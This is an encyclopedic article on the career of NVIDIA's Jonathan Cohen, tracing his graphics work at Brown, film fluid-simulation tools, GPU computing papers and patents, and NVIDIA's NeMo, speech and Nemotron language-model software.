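# Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice president of applied research: career, work and stated views on AI safety

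## Who Jonathan Cohen is and how the career unfolded

Jonathan Cohen is an American software engineer and research manager, and vice president of applied research at NVIDIA, the California company whose chips run many of the world's large AI systems. Cohen works on language models and the software around them, including NeMo, which NVIDIA makes for building, adapting and running such models. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대*, reported for the Korean news site iNews24 from NVIDIA's AI Day in Seoul on 9 November 2026, where Cohen gave a keynote as vice president of applied research. Cohen earlier took a degree at Brown University, worked in film visual effects for several years, spent about eight years at NVIDIA and about three at Apple, and then returned to NVIDIA. The full sequence has to be pieced together from short profiles, news items, patents and bibliographies, which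 disagree on some of the dates.

### GPUs, CUDA and large language models

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires running the same formula for each of a million or more pixels. An ordinary computer's central processor has a few powerful cores that run varied instructions quickly. A GPU has thousands of weaker arithmetic units, which are very fast when the steps of a calculation are independent but of little use when each step depends on the one before.

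Many calculations outside graphics also consist of independent parts. A program that simulates water divides space into small cells and applies the same equations of motion to each. A neural network layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs, y_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j, where x is the list of inputs and w is a table of learned weights. No output depends on another in the same layer, so the chip can work on all of them at once.

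CUDA is NVIDIA's system for writing general-purpose programs that run on its GPUs. The programmer writes a function for a single element, such as one cell of simulated water, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it across the data. MacRumors' *Apple Hires Nvidia AI Director With Experience in Self-Driving Car Systems* (2015) mentioned air traffic control and blood flow prediction among its uses. Most people who rely on CUDA never write such functions. They call libraries, which are collections of routines that specialists have tuned for the hardware, and Cohen spent much of his first period at NVIDIA working on these. In a November 2024 interview, Fiddler AI's *Inference, Guardrails, and Observability for LLMs with Jonathan Cohen*, he explained that a chip company writes so much software because the gains from software and hardware multiply. An algorithm that is twice as efficient, running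 on hardware that is twice as efficient, gives a fourfold improvement.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A program then picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Each step uses nearly the same weighted sums as above, on a very large scale. Cohen's example in the interview was Llama 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, which will not fit on a small GPU. At two bytes per weight, it needs 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of the 80-gigabyte GPUs then common in data centres.

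### From Brown University to NVIDIA

Cohen received a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from Brown in 2000, according to *Jonathan Cohen*, an undated page on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. This is consistent with the *BibTeX records* from dblp, a computer science bibliography, which include three papers from 1999 and 2000 on sketching and modelling three-dimensional shapes, all with John F. Hughes, a computer graphics professor at Brown.

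The Org's profile lists work in "the visual effects industry" after the degree, but gives no dates or employers. Papers and conference talks fill part of the gap. In 2001 and 2003 Cohen published with Paul Debevec, a graphics researcher known for capturing real light and objects for use in computer images; one of these works was about the Parthenon sculptures. The publications don't show who employed Cohen in those years, and neither The Org nor NVIDIA's biography mentions the collaboration.

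Cohen and Molemaker's *Practical Simulation of Surface Tension Flows* (2004) describes work at the effects studio Rhythm & Hues on *The Cat in the Hat*, which was released in cinemas in 2003. Cohen later shared an Academy technical award for the studio's fluid tools. The page *Jonathan M. Cohen* in the archive of SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, gives Sony Pictures Imageworks as the affiliation and lists two talks from 2007, one of them on *Spider-Man 3*. Cohen therefore worked in film from 2003 at the latest until about 2007. The months when each job began and ended are not on record.

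Cohen then joined NVIDIA in 2008. MacRumors, citing his LinkedIn page, reported that he started as a senior research scientist, held several other posts, and became director of deep learning software in 2015. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) 9to5Mac's *Apple poaches Nvidia deep learning exec for rumored self-driving car project* described him as director of deep learning "since 2008", which combines the year he joined with the last of these titles. The MacRumors account is more credible because it separates the two and names his first post.

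Cohen's duties as director are less certain, because press coverage in 2015 focused on cars. Engadget's *Apple poaches NVIDIA's artificial intelligence leader* described Cohen's last job at NVIDIA as centred on technology like Drive PX, a computer that lets a car recognise objects in its camera images. Cohen had presented Drive PX at the CES trade show that January. AppleInsider's *Apple hires away Nvidia's director of deep learning software* (2015) described a broader role that covered the CUDA libraries and the software for GPU acceleration within NVIDIA's Tesla business. Tesla was NVIDIA's name for its scientific computing GPUs and was unrelated to the carmaker.

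The broader description fits the other evidence better. Cohen's only 2015 paper is about AmgX, a GPU library for solving large systems of equations, and Cohen's NVIDIA patents from that year cover computations on graphs, meaning networks of nodes and links. The Org credits Cohen with helping to found NVIDIA's deep learning software organisation. Cars were one use for that software, but the trade show talk is weak evidence that Cohen worked mainly on cars.

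### Apple and the return to NVIDIA

Cohen moved to Apple in October 2015. The news seems to rest on a single source, his own updated LinkedIn page, which the technology site Re/code noticed. MacDailyNews' *Apple hires NVIDIA’s artificial intelligence director* (2015) quoted the report by Re/code's Mark Bergen, who noted that Cohen described his new job only as "I build software". MacRumors, AppleInsider and 9to5Mac also cited Re/code, so their agreement on the date adds little confirmation.

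Nearly everything else in those articles was speculation about a car that Apple had not announced. Chris Nicholson, a co-founder of the deep learning company Skymind, told Re/code that the implications were "pretty clear", because NVIDIA's GPUs already powered automatic driving systems. Engadget said Cohen might instead work on AI for Apple's phones or computers, and MacRumors noted that Apple used deep learning for Siri and its maps.

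Later profiles give the car theory some support. The Org lists Cohen as director of engineering for AI and autonomous technologies, and says several research and development teams for algorithms were created during this period. "Autonomous technologies" plausibly covers self-driving, but The Org doesn't name a product or team, or give a headcount. NVIDIA's *Jonathan Cohen*, the biography on the company's blog, confirms that he was a director of engineering and stayed three years, but doesn't describe his work.

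The job also left no visible trace in research. The CSAuthors publication list for Jonathan M. Cohen shows no papers between 2015 and 2019, and the patent index Trea lists patents under Cohen's name belonging to Sony and NVIDIA but none belonging to Apple. The lack of papers proves little by itself, because the same list has gaps of similar length from 2010 to 2015 and from 2019 to 2024, when Cohen was at NVIDIA. But without papers or patents, outsiders have no independent way to check the claim about the teams.

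Cohen probably returned to NVIDIA in September 2018. The Org gives that date as the start of Cohen's time as vice president of applied research, and also lists an earlier NVIDIA post as senior director of AI software. But NVIDIA's biography shows that the senior directorship came after Apple, since it describes Cohen as senior director in the present tense and Apple as a past employer. It also mentions NeMo, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in a 2019 paper. The Org therefore probably attached the date of Cohen's return to the most recent title. This is an inference, but the lengths of Cohen's stays at the companies support it.

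| Period | Dates | Length from the dates | Length as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period at NVIDIA | 2008 to October 2015 | Just under 7 to just under 8 years | 8 years (NVIDIA) |
| Apple | October 2015 to September 2018 | Just under 3 years | 3 years (NVIDIA) |
| Second period at NVIDIA, up to the interview | September 2018 to November 2024 | Just over 6 years | None given |
| Both periods at NVIDIA | | 13 to 14 years | About 14 years (Fiddler AI) |

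The first row gives a range because MacRumors reported only the year Cohen arrived. If Cohen started early in 2008, the total is almost exactly 14 years. If Cohen had returned well before September 2018 and been promoted that month, the stay at Apple would have been shorter than the three years given in NVIDIA's biography. The match with interviewer Krishna Gade's figure of 14 years is good evidence that Cohen returned in 2018, though Gade may have taken the figure from the LinkedIn page that was probably also The Org's source. Gade also placed Apple before NVIDIA, when it came between Cohen's two periods there.

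It is unclear when Cohen became vice president. The promotion probably came in 2019 or later, since the biography with his older title mentions NeMo, and he held the new title by the time of the 2024 interview. NVIDIA's *Jonathan Cohen* page on its Japanese site shows the "senior director" biography beside the announcement of NeMo Guardrails, a 2023 toolkit. That doesn't narrow the range, because a blog of this kind attaches one biography to all of an author's posts, and this one may not have been updated after his promotion.

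The Org shows Microsoft's logo under "Previous companies" but gives no role or dates, so the entry cannot be placed in this sequence. NVIDIA's biography and the 2015 reports do not mention Microsoft, and no source found so far explains the logo. It could refer to a student placement or a short job around 2000, which would fit between the known stages, but that is a guess. The Org also lists Brown University under "Previous companies", so the heading evidently covers more than ordinary employers. Until better evidence appears, Microsoft does not belong in a list of Cohen's jobs.

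### Other people named Jonathan Cohen

The name is common, and another Jonathan Cohen is prominent in the neighbouring field of neuroscience. Jonathan D. Cohen of Princeton University studies cognitive control, the brain's capacity to direct thought and action towards a goal. NJ ACTS's *Jonathan Cohen, M.D., Ph.D* dates the neuroscientist's arrival on the Princeton faculty to 1998, two years before the NVIDIA executive finished a first degree. Behavioral Scientist's *Jonathan Cohen* lists the neuroscientist's medical degree from the University of Pennsylvania and doctorate in psychology from Carnegie Mellon. Public profiles of the NVIDIA executive show no degree beyond the bachelor's from Brown, so a "Dr Jonathan Cohen" who writes about minds and networks is probably the neuroscientist.

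The executive's middle name, Michael, best distinguishes him from the other Jonathan Cohen. Trea's *Jonathan Cohen* lists "Jonathan Michael Cohen" on an NVIDIA patent for fluid simulation, granted in 2013, and on a 2022 NVIDIA application about training and deploying machine learning models. The shared full name connects the graphics work from his first period at NVIDIA to the AI work from his second. The page also lists four Sony patents on particles and surfaces, which match his years in film. dblp and CSAuthors both list the 2004 fluid papers and NVIDIA's 2024 language model reports under "Jonathan M. Cohen". The Academy gave the film award to "Jonathan Cohen", without a middle name, but NVIDIA's *Oscars Gold*, by Champagne, counts Jonathan Cohen among the company's researchers who hold Academy technical awards.

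Pages that software compiles from names still require care. A second Trea page, *Jonathan Cohen*, lists patents on a temperature-regulating mattress, a portable lamp and a way of enhancing video on the web. Nothing on the page connects these patents with NVIDIA, and their subjects are so varied that they may belong to two people. The SIGGRAPH archive's page for Cohen is incomplete and out of date. It lists two talks from 2007, while dblp lists four from that year's conference and three more from 2004, and it still gives Sony as Cohen's latest affiliation, long after Cohen left.

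Patent dates can also mislead about when Cohen held each job, because patent offices take years to grant an application. Cohen's four Sony patents were granted in 2012, but Cohen had moved to NVIDIA four years earlier and was writing GPU software there. An NVIDIA patent granted in February 2019 came from an application that was already public in March 2015, before Cohen moved to Apple.

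## Film effects and GPU computing: papers, patents and an Academy award

### Drawing in three dimensions at Brown

Cohen's earliest papers, from Brown's computer graphics group, address the problem of drawing in three dimensions with a mouse or pen that moves in only two. A line on the screen does not fix a line in space, because each of its points could lie at any distance from the viewer. *An Interface for Sketching 3D Curves* (1999), by Cohen, Markosian and colleagues, gets the missing depth from a second stroke. The user draws the curve as it looks from the current viewpoint, then draws its shadow on the floor, as if the sun were directly overhead. Each point of the curve must lie both on the viewer's line of sight and directly above its shadow, so the program computes where the two lines meet.

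Users could draw the rope of a tetherball this way, or a camera's path through a virtual scene. Even people with artistic training found corkscrews and spirals hard to draw, because it is difficult to judge what shadow they would cast. Cohen is the first author. His co-authors are Lee Markosian, Robert Zeleznik and John F. Hughes of Brown, and Ronen Barzel of the animation studio Pixar.

*Harold* (Cohen, Hughes and Zeleznik, 2000) describes a program that lets the user draw a whole world and walk around in it. The name comes from a children's book about a boy who draws his surroundings with a purple crayon. The program keeps a drawn tree on an upright flat panel and turns the panel to face the viewer, instead of working out the tree's solid shape. This works for trees, flowers and telephone poles, which look much the same from every side, but a house looks wrong. Neighbouring panels can also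 swing through each other, so the program has a second kind of panel, anchored at both ends, for objects such as a hammock between two trees. An art student made one of the published scenes after about an hour with the program.

### Fluid tools at Rhythm & Hues

By 2003 Cohen was building tools for artists at Rhythm & Hues, this time for water, smoke and fire. He worked on two programs. One was a fluid simulator, which *Resolution Independent Volumes* (Tessendorf and Kowalski, 2011) calls Ahab. The other was Felt, short for "Field Expression Language Toolkit", a scripting language for volumetric data, meaning data that fills a space, such as the density of a cloud. Popular Science's *And the Oscar Goes To* calls the fluid simulator FELT, but Tessendorf and Kowalski both worked on these tools, so their account is more reliable.

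A simulator like Ahab works on a fixed grid, in which each cell holds a velocity and a pressure, and often a smoke density or temperature as well. The program advances time in small steps, following the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid that cannot be compressed:

∂u/∂t + u·∇u + ∇p = f  and  ∇·u = 0

In this equation, u is velocity, p is pressure and f is outside forces such as gravity. In each step, the program adds the forces to the velocities and then moves everything along with the flow. In the simplest method, the new smoke density C at a point x is the old density at the place where that fluid was one step earlier: C_new(x) = C_old(x − uΔt), where Δt is the length of the step.

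The program then has to restore the condition ∇·u = 0, which means that as much fluid enters each cell as leaves it. Adding forces and moving the fluid usually break this condition. The program therefore looks for pressures that push fluid out of overfull cells and into underfull ones. On a flat grid with square cells of width h, each pressure must satisfy

p = (p_left + p_right + p_up + p_down − h²b) / 4

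where b is the net outflow from the cell divided by Δt. Every pressure depends on its neighbours, so the program has to solve for all the cells together, usually by repeating this update many times. A correction that passes only from one cell to the next takes many rounds to cross a large grid. One remedy is multigrid, which also solves rough versions of the problem on coarser grids, where the same distance is only a few cells. Tessendorf (2010), in *Fluid Simulation in the Movies*, listed multigrid among the methods in the studio's gas simulator. Those slides date from after Cohen's time at the studio, so other people may have added some of the features.

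Grids are poor at showing small details such as spray, because a droplet may be much smaller than a grid cell. Describing a scene from the 2006 film *Happy Feet*, Popular Science reported that the software simulated fluids of different scales separately and combined them in one image, but did not explain how. Tessendorf's slides show one way. The grid carries the main body of water and tracks its surface. Thin parts of the surface erode because the grid cannot represent them, so the program turns the lost water into particles with the same mass and momentum. Artists can then add a separate simulation of surface waves, and textures for splashes and foam. The slides present *Happy Feet* as an example of the liquid simulator but do not show which of these layers the film used.

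Artists used Felt to work on such data before and after a simulation. Felt's basic object is a field, anything that returns a value for any point in space. A field may look up a value in a grid, draw on nearby particles or evaluate a formula, and the artist's script is the same in each case. A sample script from Tessendorf and Kowalski defines every point's distance from the centre, r = √(x·x), and the direction in which that distance grows, n = ∇r, without mentioning a grid. A resolution is needed only when the artist asks for stored samples. For example, a box two units on each side with cells of 0.1 units has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 cells. The developers chose this design partly because they feared many large grids would use too much memory.

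Cohen wrote the engine that does Felt's calculations, and Kowalski wrote the early parser, which reads a script and works out its structure. Both parts were working by autumn 2003, and Felt still ran on that code in 2011, with fixes and additions. Tessendorf and Kowalski list about thirty films made with the studio's volumetric tools, including *Happy Feet* and *Superman Returns*.

### The Academy award

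The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences gave Cohen, Jerry Tessendorf, Jeroen Molemaker and Michael Kowalski a Technical Achievement Award for 2007 for "the system of fluid dynamics tools at Rhythm & Hues". The citation mentions new simulation techniques and "a unique scripting language for working with volumetric data", so it covers both the simulator and Felt. The ceremony was on 9 February 2008. Six of that year's awards went to fluid systems, according to the trade publication Below the Line. The systems at the effects companies Digital Domain and Industrial Light & Magic received plaques, and the other four, including Rhythm & Hues's, received certificates.

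Tessendorf and Kowalski credit Cohen, Molemaker, Joe Mancewicz, Junyong Noh, Peter Huang and Taeyong Kim with the earliest working version of Ahab. Of these six, only Cohen and Molemaker appear in the award citation. Mancewicz and Kowalski later worked at NVIDIA, as Cohen did, and Champagne lists both among its award-winning researchers.

Cohen told Popular Science that it was a mistake to think visual effects were about simulating reality: "Reality is boring. Visual effects are about simulating something dramatic." The magazine described Cohen as a principal software engineer at Rhythm & Hues. Cohen probably did the award-winning work in that job, since a conference listing already had Cohen at Sony in 2007.

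### Fluid simulation on a GPU

Scientists who study oceans and air flows solve the same equations, but they need accurate numbers, not just a convincing picture. At NVIDIA, Cohen wrote a new simulator for this work in CUDA and tested it with Molemaker of the University of California, Los Angeles.

*A Fast Double Precision CFD Code Using CUDA* (Cohen and Molemaker, 2009) describes a computational fluid dynamics (CFD) program that simulates a fluid between a hot floor and a cold ceiling. Warm fluid rises and cold fluid sinks, forming circulating cells and eventually turbulence. The program's results matched those of a Fortran program on an eight-core central processor, and it ran about eight times faster.

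Cohen's 2009 talk for NVIDIA, *Fluid Simulation with CUDA*, gave timings for a Tesla C1060 GPU and a 2.5 GHz Intel Xeon central processor, in machines that each cost about $3,000.

| Grid | Cells | CUDA, time per step | Fortran, time per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 × 32 | 131,072 | 24 ms | 47 ms | 2.0× |
| 128 × 128 × 64 | 1,048,576 | 79 ms | 327 ms | 4.1× |
| 256 × 256 × 128 | 8,388,608 | 498 ms | 4,070 ms | 8.2× |
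| 384 × 384 × 192 | 28,311,552 | 1,616 ms | 13,670 ms | 8.5× |

The eightfold gain therefore applies only to the two largest grids. Small grids probably have too little independent work to keep all the GPU's arithmetic units busy.

This was a fairer test than many of its kind, because Cohen used all eight cores of the central processor and Molemaker's Fortran program had been optimised over about ten years. But the two programs updated cells by different methods, and the Fortran program ran thirteen of the main multigrid cycles per step, compared with seven on the GPU. The figures compare two well-made programs, each on its own hardware, so they don't isolate the speed of the chips.

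Cohen also discussed in the talk whether scientists should adapt old programs or write new ones. In one adapted program, the GPU did 75% of the work. Even if it had done its share instantly, the remaining 25% would have taken as long as before, so the program could run at most four times faster. A complete rewrite removes that limit but takes much more labour. According to the slides, Cohen wrote OpenCurrent, an open-source example of such a rewrite.

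Much of OpenCurrent's design concerns memory. The C1060 could fetch sixteen neighbouring numbers in one operation, so Cohen arranged the grid in memory to let adjacent threads (the copies of a function that run in parallel) read adjacent numbers. He estimated that this could make programs that mostly wait for data up to sixteen times faster.

### Two patents on graphs

The pressure formula calculates each cell's new value from the cells that share a side with it. If a GPU updates two neighbours at the same time, each calculation may use a value that the other is about to replace. Colouring the grid like a chessboard solves this problem, because no two cells of the same colour share a side. In a 4-by-4 grid, the GPU can update all eight black cells at once and then all eight white ones, which takes two rounds instead of sixteen single updates.

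Engineers often use irregular meshes, which fit closely around an object such as an aircraft wing but have no chessboard pattern. A program can treat such a mesh as a graph, with a node for each cell and a link between neighbours, and must give each node a different colour from its neighbours. Cohen, Bell and Garland (2015) patented a parallel method for this in *System, method, and computer program product for performing graph coloring*. The program assigns each node a random number. Nodes with a higher number than all their neighbours get one colour, and nodes with a lower number than all their neighbours get another. Two neighbours cannot both have the higher number, so they never get the same colour. The program then repeats the process on the remaining nodes with new colours.

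Suppose five cells in a row draw the numbers 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7. The cells with 0.9 and 0.7 get one colour, and those with 0.3 and 0.1 get another. The middle cell, with 0.5, gets a third colour in the next pass, although two colours would have been enough. Each extra colour adds a round of updates. This is usually acceptable, because an approximate colouring only has to provide enough parallel work to fill the GPU, as NVIDIA's *Graph Coloring* explains. Colouring the highest and lowest nodes in the same pass can halve the number of passes.

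The same NVIDIA article calls a related method "Cohen-Castonguay". It colours several sets at once using hash functions, formulas that turn a node's index into a random-looking number. Patrice Castonguay was Cohen's colleague at NVIDIA. In *Parallel Graph Coloring with Applications to the Incomplete-LU Factorization on the GPU*, Naumov, Castonguay and Cohen (2015) applied colouring to a common step in solving large systems of equations. They reported that a GPU could run this step almost eight times faster than an established library on a central processor. NVIDIA also reports a speedup of up to six times on the GPU with colouring compared with the GPU without it, which is better evidence for the value of colouring.

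Castonguay and Cohen's patent *System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Performing Graph Aggregation* (2015) describes a parallel way to build the coarser grids that multigrid needs. Each node chooses a neighbour, and two nodes that choose each other merge into one, which the inventors call a handshake. If every cell of the 4-by-4 grid found a partner, the 16 cells would become eight pairs, and another round could merge these into four groups. But some cells find no partner at first and have to try again. This method may not need colouring. Castonguay and Cohen mention fluid simulation as one of its uses.

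### cuDNN and NVIDIA's deep learning group

In 2014, research groups training neural networks on GPUs often had to write their own routines for the heaviest calculations and retune them for each new generation of chips. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) introduced a library of such routines that any group could call from its own software. The most important routine was convolution, which takes up most of the computing time in many image-recognition networks. A convolution slides a small table of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the results.

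NVIDIA already had a very fast routine for multiplying matrices, and a convolution can be written as a matrix multiplication. For example, a 3-by-3 filter fits on a 4-by-4 image in four positions. The filter's nine weights form a single row, a 1-by-9 matrix. The nine pixels under the filter at each position form a column, and the four columns side by side form a 9-by-4 matrix. Multiplying the two gives a 1-by-4 matrix with all four results.

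The drawback is that the matrix takes more memory than the image. The image has 16 pixels, but the 9-by-4 matrix has 36 entries because the filter positions overlap and the four central pixels each appear four times. Larger filters make this much worse. One layer in the paper's tests applies 9-by-9 filters to a batch of 128 inputs, each with 96 channels of 64-by-64 values. At four bytes per number, the input takes about 0.2 gigabytes and the full matrix would take about 12.5 gigabytes.

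cuDNN never stores the full matrix. The multiplication routine works on small blocks anyway, so the library assembles each block from the original image when it is needed, in the small, fast memory on the chip itself. It fetches the next block while it multiplies the current one. The price is some extra arithmetic to work out which pixel belongs where. The authors rejected a method based on Fourier transforms because it needed a lot of temporary memory. They also decided against computing convolutions directly, since that would have required many specialised versions for different sizes of image, filter and batch.

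The main test used Caffe, a popular program for building neural networks, on a Tesla K40 GPU. With cuDNN, 200 training steps ran 1.36 times as fast. The paper gives the totals as 290,106 and 213,431 seconds, but the unit is probably milliseconds, since the larger figure would otherwise be more than three days for 200 steps. cuDNN ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, a specialised rival, and did best on small batches. The bigger benefit may have been that researchers could get this speed without writing GPU code.

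The Org says Cohen was "instrumental in founding NVIDIA's deep learning software organization", and the paper makes this plausible. Cohen is the fourth of its seven authors. Sharan Chetlur, Cliff Woolley, Philippe Vandermersch and John Tran also worked at NVIDIA, Bryan Catanzaro was at the Chinese internet company Baidu, and Evan Shelhamer was at the University of California, Berkeley. This places Cohen in a small group working on NVIDIA's deep learning software in 2014, the year before Cohen became director of that field. But the paper is about a library and does not describe how NVIDIA set up the organization. It would support the same claim equally well for the other four NVIDIA authors.

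The order of the names doesn't help much either, because they are grouped by employer. The paper does not state who designed the method, wrote the code or managed the work, so shared authorship shows that Cohen took part, but not how much Cohen did. The evidence for Felt is stronger because two colleagues described which part each person wrote. A similar account from one of the cuDNN authors, or an NVIDIA document about how the group began, would test the founding claim much better.

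## Speech and language software: NeMo, BioNeMo and Nemotron

### The NeMo toolkit

In September 2019, about a year after Cohen's return, NVIDIA's speech and language researchers published a paper on NeMo, short for "Neural Modules". Libraries like cuDNN had already sped up the individual calculations in a neural network. NeMo dealt with the later problem of joining large pieces of a network that different people had written.

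*NeMo* (Kuchaiev, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines a neural module as a component that computes typed outputs from typed inputs, meaning that every input and output carries a description of its data. A module is usually a group of layers with one recognisable job, such as an encoder, which turns sound into numbers that later layers can use more easily.

Networks pass data as tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two axes. A tensor for a batch of speech might hold 32 recordings, with 500 moments in each recording and 64 measurements at each moment. Standard deep learning software records the length of each axis but not its meaning. If an encoder puts time first and the decoder after it takes recordings first, the decoder treats 32 recordings of 500 moments as 500 recordings of 32 moments. The program still runs, because both lengths vary in normal use, but the model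 never learns its task. NeMo compares the description of the encoder's output axes with that of the decoder's input axes as soon as the developer connects the modules, and stops with an error if the axes are in the wrong order.

The types also form a hierarchy. A spectrogram, which gives the strength of each sound frequency over time, is one kind of "channel" data. NeMo therefore accepts a spectrogram where a module needs channel data, but rejects the reverse connection, because channel data isn't always a spectrogram. It also rejects a spectrogram with 64 frequencies where the next module needs 40 channels.

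The paper's first example is a speech recogniser made of four modules. One loads spectrograms and their transcripts. An encoder processes the spectrograms, a decoder gives a probability for each character at each moment, and a loss module measures how far the result is from the transcript. The paper then describes another recogniser, whose decoder writes the text one symbol at a time. It keeps the loading module and the encoder, replaces the other two, and adds a small connector because the new decoder needs data in a different shape.

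These examples show that developers can reuse modules in realistic models, but the paper does not measure how many mistakes the type checks catch or how much time they save. NeMo ran only on PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework, although it was designed to work with other frameworks.

### Jasper and later speech models

The encoder in both examples came from Jasper, a speech recogniser that the same group had published five months earlier. Older recognisers combined several separately trained parts, such as one for sounds and one for pronunciation. *Jasper* (Li, Lavrukhin and colleagues, 2019) replaced these two parts with a single convolutional network that converts sound to characters.

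Jasper cuts a recording into 20-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, and its filters slide along the time axis. The largest version has 333 million weights and 54 layers, made up of ten blocks of five convolutional layers and four extra layers. Networks this deep are hard to train, so shortcuts carry each block's output directly to all the later blocks. Jasper uses only simple operations that a GPU can merge into a few fast routines.

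They tested Jasper on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On the "clean" test recordings, Jasper had an error rate of 3.86% by itself. A separate language model that chose among possible transcripts reduced this to 2.95%. This was a record when they first submitted the paper, but a rival system had reached 2.5% before they finished revising it. Jasper's error rate was much higher, 16.2%, on one set of recorded telephone conversations.

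NVIDIA's speech models now cover many more languages and tasks. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that transcribes and translates 25 European languages. On English, it is more accurate than OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 and ten times faster. *TurboBias 2.0* (2026) runs its tests on another NVIDIA model, which transcribes speech in short chunks as it arrives and reuses its earlier calculations. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) introduces a model that can take in and produce speech at the same time, and can call other software during a conversation.

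Boris Ginsburg, who co-wrote the Jasper and NeMo papers with Cohen, is the last author on the Canary paper, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Cohen is not an author, so by 2025 Ginsburg was probably closer than Cohen to the daily work on speech models.

### From toolkit to platform

In November 2024, Cohen described NeMo to Fiddler AI as a platform for creating and operating "modern AI systems". It still included open-source Python tools for training, adapting and evaluating models. NVIDIA was also adding microservices, small programs that each do one job and communicate over a network. Customers could combine these with their own software or other companies' products. NeMo still used interchangeable modules, but a module could now be a complete running model.

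Cohen explained the wider scope by describing a cycle that NVIDIA calls a flywheel. A company deploys a model and logs what it does. Staff sort the good answers from the bad and correct the mistakes. The company then retrains the model on the corrected examples and deploys it again. Cohen's examples of suitable tasks included checking receipts against a company's reimbursement policy. If the model wrongly rejects a receipt, the employee can appeal to a person, whose decision could then serve as a training example.

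The cycle only works if someone or something notices the mistakes. Cohen did not think any AI at the time was as good as a human at evaluating responses, but he thought language models could do much of this checking because they can review far more answers than people can.

The only microservice on general release at the time of the interview was NIM, short for NVIDIA Inference Microservice. A NIM is a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. It contains a model, software that NVIDIA has tuned to run the model quickly on a GPU, and an interface through which other programs send requests. Customers download it and run it on their own machines or in a cloud of their choice. Cohen said this mattered most to customers with sensitive data, such as medical records, because they control where the data goes and whether anyone logs it. However, customers have to provide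 the GPUs and keep the service running themselves.

Cohen's success story was Amdocs, which supplies billing and customer service software to telecoms companies. Amdocs used NIM, together with NVIDIA models for finding relevant documents, to build systems that look up information before they answer. Speaking from memory, Cohen reported these results:

| Measure | Reduction Cohen recalled |
|---|---|
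| Latency (the delay before an answer) | 80% |
| Cost of preparing data | 60% |
| Cost of running the models | 40% |

Cohen attributed the figures to Amdocs and said that accuracy had not suffered. After giving the costs, he added "if I'm getting this right". The figures don't show how much of the gain came from NIM, because the system used for comparison called models on several other companies' servers. Amdocs had moved the models onto its own infrastructure, which shortened network delays, and could choose a suitable size of model for each task.

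A later test suggests that the container itself adds little or no speed. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a small language model, compares the model's NIM with vLLM, an open-source program for running models. With the same settings, the two handled requests at rates within 1% of each other. The large gain came from a small "draft" model inside the NIM, which guesses the next seven word fragments. The main model checks the guesses together, which is quicker than producing them one by one. The draft model raised the speed for a single user on one type of GPU from 125 to 341 fragments per second. A NIM is therefore useful mostly because NVIDIA has already chosen and tested such components for the customer.

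### Riva and BioNeMo

The Org credits Cohen's leadership for two other products, Riva and BioNeMo. Riva is NVIDIA's software for adding speech recognition and synthetic speech to applications. The Org also says he led work on conversational AI algorithms as senior director, which fits the 2019 papers. Its profile of him is the only evidence found so far for his part in Riva, and it gives no details.

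BioNeMo is NVIDIA's software for AI models in biology, many of which treat a protein or a stretch of DNA as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. *BioNeMo Framework* (St. John, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a library for building such models for drug discovery. In December 2026, NVIDIA announced CodonFM 5B, a BioNeMo model for designing new therapies.

The evidence for Cohen's part in BioNeMo is slightly stronger than for Riva. Krishna Gade of Fiddler AI introduced him as having worked on many "foundation models for human biology", and Cohen listed protein models among those available as NIMs. But Cohen is not a lead author on the BioNeMo paper, so his role was more likely management than research.

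### Nemotron

The first Nemotron report with Cohen's name on it is *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, February 2024). It describes a model with about 15 billion weights, which NVIDIA trained on 8 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) in about 13 days, using up to 2,304 GPUs. The team wanted the best general-purpose model that would fit on a single data-centre GPU. The model's weights take up about 31 of the 80 gigabytes available. A small model trained on more text can match a larger one and costs less to run. Nemotron-4 15B beat all open models of similar size in four of seven areas, but trailed some of them in mathematics.

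Four months later, NVIDIA released a much larger model, which it promoted as a source of training data for other models. According to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), language models generated over 98% of the data NVIDIA used to teach the new model to follow instructions and hold conversations. One model wrote questions on thousands of topics, and models also answered them. A "reward model" then rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness so the team could filter out bad ones. People contributed only about 20,000 examples, half of which helped train the reward model.

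NVIDIA later restarted the numbering, so the Nemotron 3 models of 2025 and 2026 are newer than Nemotron-4. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest of them, which has 550 billion weights but uses only 55 billion for each token. Many of its layers contain 512 small networks called experts, and the model selects 22 of them for each token. Most large language models compare each token with all the earlier ones, which is slow and takes a lot of memory in long texts. Nemotron 3 Ultra replaces most of these comparisons with "Mamba" layers, which keep a fixed-size running summary of the earlier tokens.

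In NVIDIA's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra was about as accurate as the best open models and produced text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three Chinese rivals. NVIDIA ran its model on its own serving software and the rivals on vLLM, so the software may account for part of the difference in speed.

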